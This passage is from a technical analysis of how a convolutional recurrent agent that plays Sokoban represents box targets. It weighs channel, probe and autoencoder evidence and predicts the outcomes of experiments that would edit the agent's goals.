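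The DRC is the opposite case, with strong evidence of planning but only one kind of goal in training. The Craftax write-up calls retargeting infeasible in Sokoban because of the nature of the game. That is reasonable for the rule that boxes belong on targets, which never varied, but the targets' positions did, and the DRC records them in channels that researchers can edit.

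## Are the target squares an input to the planner or part of it?

The positions of the targets are an input to the planner, but the rule that boxes belong on targets is probably part of its weights. The network plans for whichever squares the board marks as targets. Signals from those squares go directly into the channels that hold the plan, where they start some routes and stop others. The network doesn't keep the target positions in one place for the rest of the planner to read. The claim about the weights is an inference from this wiring, because FAR.AI's papers report no experiment that gives the network a false target.

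### Extra boxes, and no player

The targets are in different places in every level, so a player that always aimed for the same squares would fail. The number of targets can change too. Bush and colleagues trained their agent only on levels with four boxes, then read out its plans in three hand-made levels with five boxes and two with six. The planned routes still connected boxes to targets, which suggests that the planner doesn't have exactly four internal places for targets. This fits the earlier finding by Guez and colleagues that a DRC's solve rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes.

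The agent also planned routes from boxes to targets in the levels without a player, although it had never encountered such levels and could not affect them. Bush and colleagues concluded that the network searches for ways to connect boxes to targets wherever both are present.

The researchers designed these few levels to make the plans easy to see, and the results would look much the same with or without a separate record of the targets. A convolution applies the same weights at every square. If a target starts a route wherever it appears, a fifth target will start a fifth route without the network needing a list of targets. The levels also keep the rule that boxes belong on targets.

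### Channels that mark the targets

The eight entity channels are the best candidates for a separate record. The table below lists the informal descriptions that Taufeeque and colleagues gave them in 2025. The last column gives each channel's correlation in the regression described earlier.

| Layer | What the channel marks | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Targets, with boxes and the agent negative | 96.6% |
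| 1 | The agent, with targets in two of the gates | 75.5% |
| 2 | The agent, and more faintly targets, in one gate | 87.5% |
| 2 | Targets, with boxes negative and traces of the agent's future path | 99.0% |
| 2 | Targets, as negative values | 63.7% |
| 2 | Squares above and below a target | 56.8% |
| 3 | The agent standing below a box on a target, and similar positions | 39.2% |
| 3 | Boxes and targets that are still unsolved | 95.6% |

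Only about half of these channels mainly mark targets. The others mostly follow the agent or respond to particular arrangements of the agent, a box and a target.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had looked for similar information with sparse autoencoders, which they trained on the activations of one square at a time. In the last layer, they found separate features for all targets, for targets that already hold a box, and for boxes and targets that are still unsolved. Single channels identified the same squares about equally well:

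| What the feature marks | F1 of the autoencoder feature | F1 of the best channel |
|---|---|---|
| All four targets | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unsolved boxes and targets | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| Targets that hold a box | 91.6% | 93.0% |

One channel accounts for the last two rows. It is positive where a box or target is unsolved and negative where a box stands on a target, so it is close to a map of the remaining work.

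These scores are high, but they are weak evidence for a goal slot. One earlier test was that a goal slot should predict the goal better than the network's input does. Here the input already contains the answer, because empty targets and boxes on targets have different colours. The network could produce all three features by copying the board. The scores show that information about the targets is still available in the last layer, but not that the planner takes its destinations from there.

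The autoencoders also could not have found a goal stored as a pattern across distant squares, such as a record that a particular box should go to a particular target, because each one processed a single square at a time.

### Target signals inside the plan

The encoder also sends the targets directly to the path channels. Its merged kernels start routes beside a target, on the side from which a box would arrive. In all three layers, Taufeeque and colleagues found filters that detect the agent, boxes or targets and feed the path channels.

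For example, a target on square 5 of a row adds activity to a "box right" channel at square 4 and to a "box left" channel at square 6. At square 5 itself, it has to reduce activity in both channels, because both routes should end there. In one level, the researchers traced this stop signal partly to the encoder and partly to target channels in layer 1.

One red pixel therefore has different effects on different squares, channels and layers. The network has 80 kernels for the encoded board, one for each of the four gates in its 20 box channels. Not all of these kernels carry a signal from the targets. For example, in one "box right" channel of layer 1, the kernel the researchers displayed starts routes only at boxes and the agent. But target signals enter at many points, so editing any one channel would probably leave most of them in place.

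These weights seem to make up the rule that boxes belong on targets. Positive weights beside a target make routes lead there, and negative weights on the target make them stop there. Unlike A\*, the network has no separate goal test. The weights that define a successful ending also generate half of the routes, because every backward route starts at a target.

The labels of individual channels also suggest that goals and plans are mixed. One long-term "box right" channel responds to pushes that end on a target, and its activity increases towards the target. A channel in the combined group marks possible paths to targets. Conversely, the entity channel with the 99% correlation also carries traces of the agent's future path. These descriptions are informal, and a channel can correlate with something without the network using that information. Still, they make it hard to divide the channels into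 one set for goals and another for plans.

### What erasing the channels can show

Erasing the memory of all 37 non-path channels, which include the entity channels, lowered the solve rate by only 10.5%. But the board still showed the targets at every tick, so the entity channels would have recovered the target positions immediately. The result shows that the network has little need to store these positions, but it could still depend heavily on the channels that mark them.

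A brief note in the appendix offers some support for this. Taufeeque and colleagues call the entity channel with the 99% correlation "very important" because ablating it changed 18 of 20 levels. They don't say there how they ablated it, whether the agent then failed or only played differently, or what happened to the boxes' destinations. Ablating a channel that helps routes stop in the right place could have this effect even if the channel isn't a goal slot.

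### A probe for the next target

In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues ran the closest existing experiment to editing the goal. They trained one linear probe to mark the target that will receive the next box, and another to mark the next box that the agent will move. They then edited the activations so that the next-target probe marked a different square.

The probe reached an F1 of 54.3%, compared with 86.4% for the probe that predicts box directions. Editing with it changed the agent's move in only 4.6% of cases on average. The best-case figure was 13.2%, but three independent tries at 4.6% each would produce the same result, so it adds no evidence of control.

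The simplest explanation is that the network has no slot for its current target. But the F1 score suggests that the probe may not have found a record of the next target at all. Consider a rule that marks every empty target without knowing which comes next. When four targets are empty, one of its four marks is correct, and when one is empty, its only mark is correct. If the agent spends equal time with four, three, two and one empty targets, then 4 out of every 10 marks are correct. The rule never misses the next target, so its recall is 100% and its F1 is

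2 × 0.4 × 1 / (0.4 + 1) ≈ 57%.

Time isn't split so evenly in real games, and the probe might not follow this rule. But its score is no higher than we might expect from knowing only which targets are empty, and the board already shows that.

If the probe learned mostly to recognise empty targets, that would explain why the edits had a weak effect, because making another empty target look more like an empty target would give the network no new information.

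Editing with a probe can also work poorly even when the network uses the information the probe detects, as the comparison with single-channel edits showed for the agent's own steps. An edit at a target's square would also leave the rest of the planned route in place, which could outweigh the edit.

Such a probe may also have nothing to find, because the next target depends on the order in which the agent delivers the boxes, and nobody has found where the network represents that order. The next-box probe predicted well, so the network contains information about which box comes next, but editing with that probe had much less effect than editing box directions. The agent's planned path leads to one box before another, so a probe could predict the next box from that path even if the network makes no separate decision about it.

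### Two boxes for one target

The DRC appears to pair boxes with targets as routes connect, since some of its plans send two boxes to the same place. A planner with an explicit list of goals could instead assign each box its own target before planning the routes.

Bush and colleagues show five levels in which this happens and the network then corrects it. In one of them, the upper-left box can reach only the leftmost target. For the first three ticks, the network plans to push this box and the lower-left box there. Over the next two ticks, it redirects the lower-left box to a target at the top of the board. In another level, the network first plans to send a box to a target it needs for a different box. It then connects the first box to a route it has already built to another target.

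The known wiring allows such conflicts. In this small level, both boxes are three squares from the upper target and five from the lower one:

```
###########
# @       #
# $  .  $ #
#         #
#    .    #
###########
```

The left box's shortest route uses the "box right" channels, and the right box's shortest route uses the "box left" channels. The two routes approach the upper target from opposite sides and share no square from which a box has to be pushed. The winner-takes-all mechanism makes directions compete only at the same square, so it would not detect that both routes end at the same target.

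The lower target also starts its own route, which can grow until it reaches one of the boxes, where it competes with the old route. This could explain how the network connects a box to a route it has already built. It doesn't explain why the new route wins, since an established route normally suppresses later ones, or how the network identifies which of the two boxes has no other option. Something must weaken the conflicting route, but researchers have not traced what.

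Bush and colleagues interpret the corrections as evidence that the agent has learned that a box fills the target it stands on. That may be right, since the last layer distinguishes filled targets from empty ones. But in these examples, neither box had reached the target when the plan changed, so the network must have inferred the conflict from the planned routes. These are five selected examples, so they can't show how often the network succeeds at this.

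Sometimes it never does. In the training level mentioned earlier, FAR.AI's agent keeps swapping two boxes on one target until time runs out. The point for placing one box only cancels the point lost by removing the other, and every step carries a penalty, so the swaps lower the agent's total reward.

Taufeeque and colleagues compare this to "Sussman's anomaly", which Gerald Sussman described in 1973. In the usual version, block C stands on block A, block B is on the table, and the aim is to stack A on B and B on C. A planner that treats these as separate jobs will finish one and then have to undo it to do the other. The Sokoban level looks similar because the agent keeps undoing its own progress. But Sussman's problem is about how to order two compatible jobs, and the agent's two jobs are incompatible because one target can't hold two boxes.

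Such failures are rare, but they suggest that the network either has no explicit list that gives each target to only one box, or has one that doesn't always control the routes.

### Predictions for three edits

Both FAR.AI papers express the hope that this network will help researchers identify a model's goals. Neither paper reports any of the three edits below, so the results given for them are predictions from the network's known wiring.

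| Edit | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Move a target on the board during a game | The agent usually replans, but sometimes follows the old route |
| Write a false target into the entity channels | Some routes change, but boxes seldom go to the false target |
| Make the encoder treat a different marker as the target | The agent plans for the new marker as well as it did for the old one |

Moving a target before the game starts only creates a new level, which the agent should handle as usual. Moving it during the game is a better test, because the hidden state already contains a route to the old position. In the closest existing experiment, Bush and colleagues changed the walls. The agent always replanned when its route was blocked, but sometimes kept its route when a shorter one opened.

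A moved target starts a new route at once, because the encoder sends the new position to every layer at the next tick. The corridor rule from earlier shows what could happen. There, the box was on square 2 and the target on square 7. Suppose the target moves to square 5 after tick 6, while the player stands still:

| Tick | 1 (player) | 2 (box) | 3 | 4 | 5 (new target) | 6 | 7 (old target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
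| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

The new stop signal cuts the route at square 5. The part beyond that square loses its support and fades to about an eighth of its former strength within three ticks, the time of one move. Some activity briefly appears at square 7 because the old target no longer stops the route there.

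This is the easy case, because both targets require the same first push. If the new target is in another direction, the old route will suppress the new one at the box's square. Nothing marks the old route as wrong, because the old target is now an ordinary floor square. The agent should therefore make more mistakes when the target moves late in the game, after the old route has had time to settle. It might also push the box past the old target's position, because the stop signal there is gone.

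If the agent did replan well, this would confirm that target positions are an input. It would be little evidence on whether the network also stores them in a replaceable slot, because the change would affect both the entity channels and the path channels.

Editing the agent's entity channels would test whether the target squares are an input to the planner or part of it. A researcher would leave the board unchanged, remove a real target from the channels and add a false one at an ordinary floor square. The edit would have to be repeated at every tick, since the encoder keeps supplying the true positions. It should count as a success only if the agent brings a box to the false target and leaves it there. Random edits of the same size would serve as a control.

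In the wiring traced so far, the entity channels mainly help stop routes, while the encoder starts them. A false target in the entity channels might therefore cut short a route that crosses that square, but it should seldom cause the agent to push a box there from elsewhere. The agent should still push boxes to the real target, because the encoder would continue to start routes beside it.

This is the least certain of the three predictions because the researchers traced the stop signals in a selected example, and 21 channels have no label. The unexplained mechanism that divides targets between boxes may also depend on the channel for unsolved boxes and targets, so making a target look solved in that channel could cause the agent to ignore that target. If boxes went to false targets as reliably as to real ones, the entity channels would be a good candidate for a slot that holds target positions,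 and the current account of the wiring would be missing an important connection.

Such a result is possible, since Mini and colleagues often redirected a maze agent by editing a channel that tracked the cheese.

**Changing the marker.** Suppose a researcher paints some floor squares with a new marker and changes the encoder so that it treats this marker as a target, and the old one as floor. If x is the picture, W the encoder's first set of weights and M the exchange of markers, then

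(W M) x = W (M x).

The left side is the edited encoder applied to the original picture, and the right side is the original encoder applied to a repainted picture. The two give identical results, so the rest of the network receives the same input either way. If the exchange is exact, the agent must play as well as it would on an ordinary level with targets in those places.

An exact exchange is easier in the Cambridge agent, whose input has a separate indicator for each kind of square. A researcher could add an indicator for the new marker and give it the old target indicator's weights. FAR.AI's agent receives only three colour values per square. Swapping its red and blue weights would make it process blue squares as red targets, but it would also affect the boxes. Brown is a mixture of red and green, so the network would process a brown box as blue-green, a colour that did not appear in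 training.

The edit also has to cover target squares occupied by a box or the agent. If the researcher changed only the marker for an empty target, a box on the new target would still look like a box on plain floor. The agent should push a box there, but it would then see the box as off target and might push it away again.

A complete exchange would pass the tests of redirection and competence, and it would work for target arrangements the agent had never seen. But it would be equivalent to changing which squares on the board are targets, and the network would still follow the rule that boxes belong on targets.

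That limits the goals the network could be given this way. It could deliver boxes to any reachable squares that someone marks. But a goal such as "put all the boxes next to each other" has many possible solutions, and the network would need to choose between them to plan for that goal itself. If it is given marked squares instead, the researcher would have to choose them first, and so do part of the planning outside the network.
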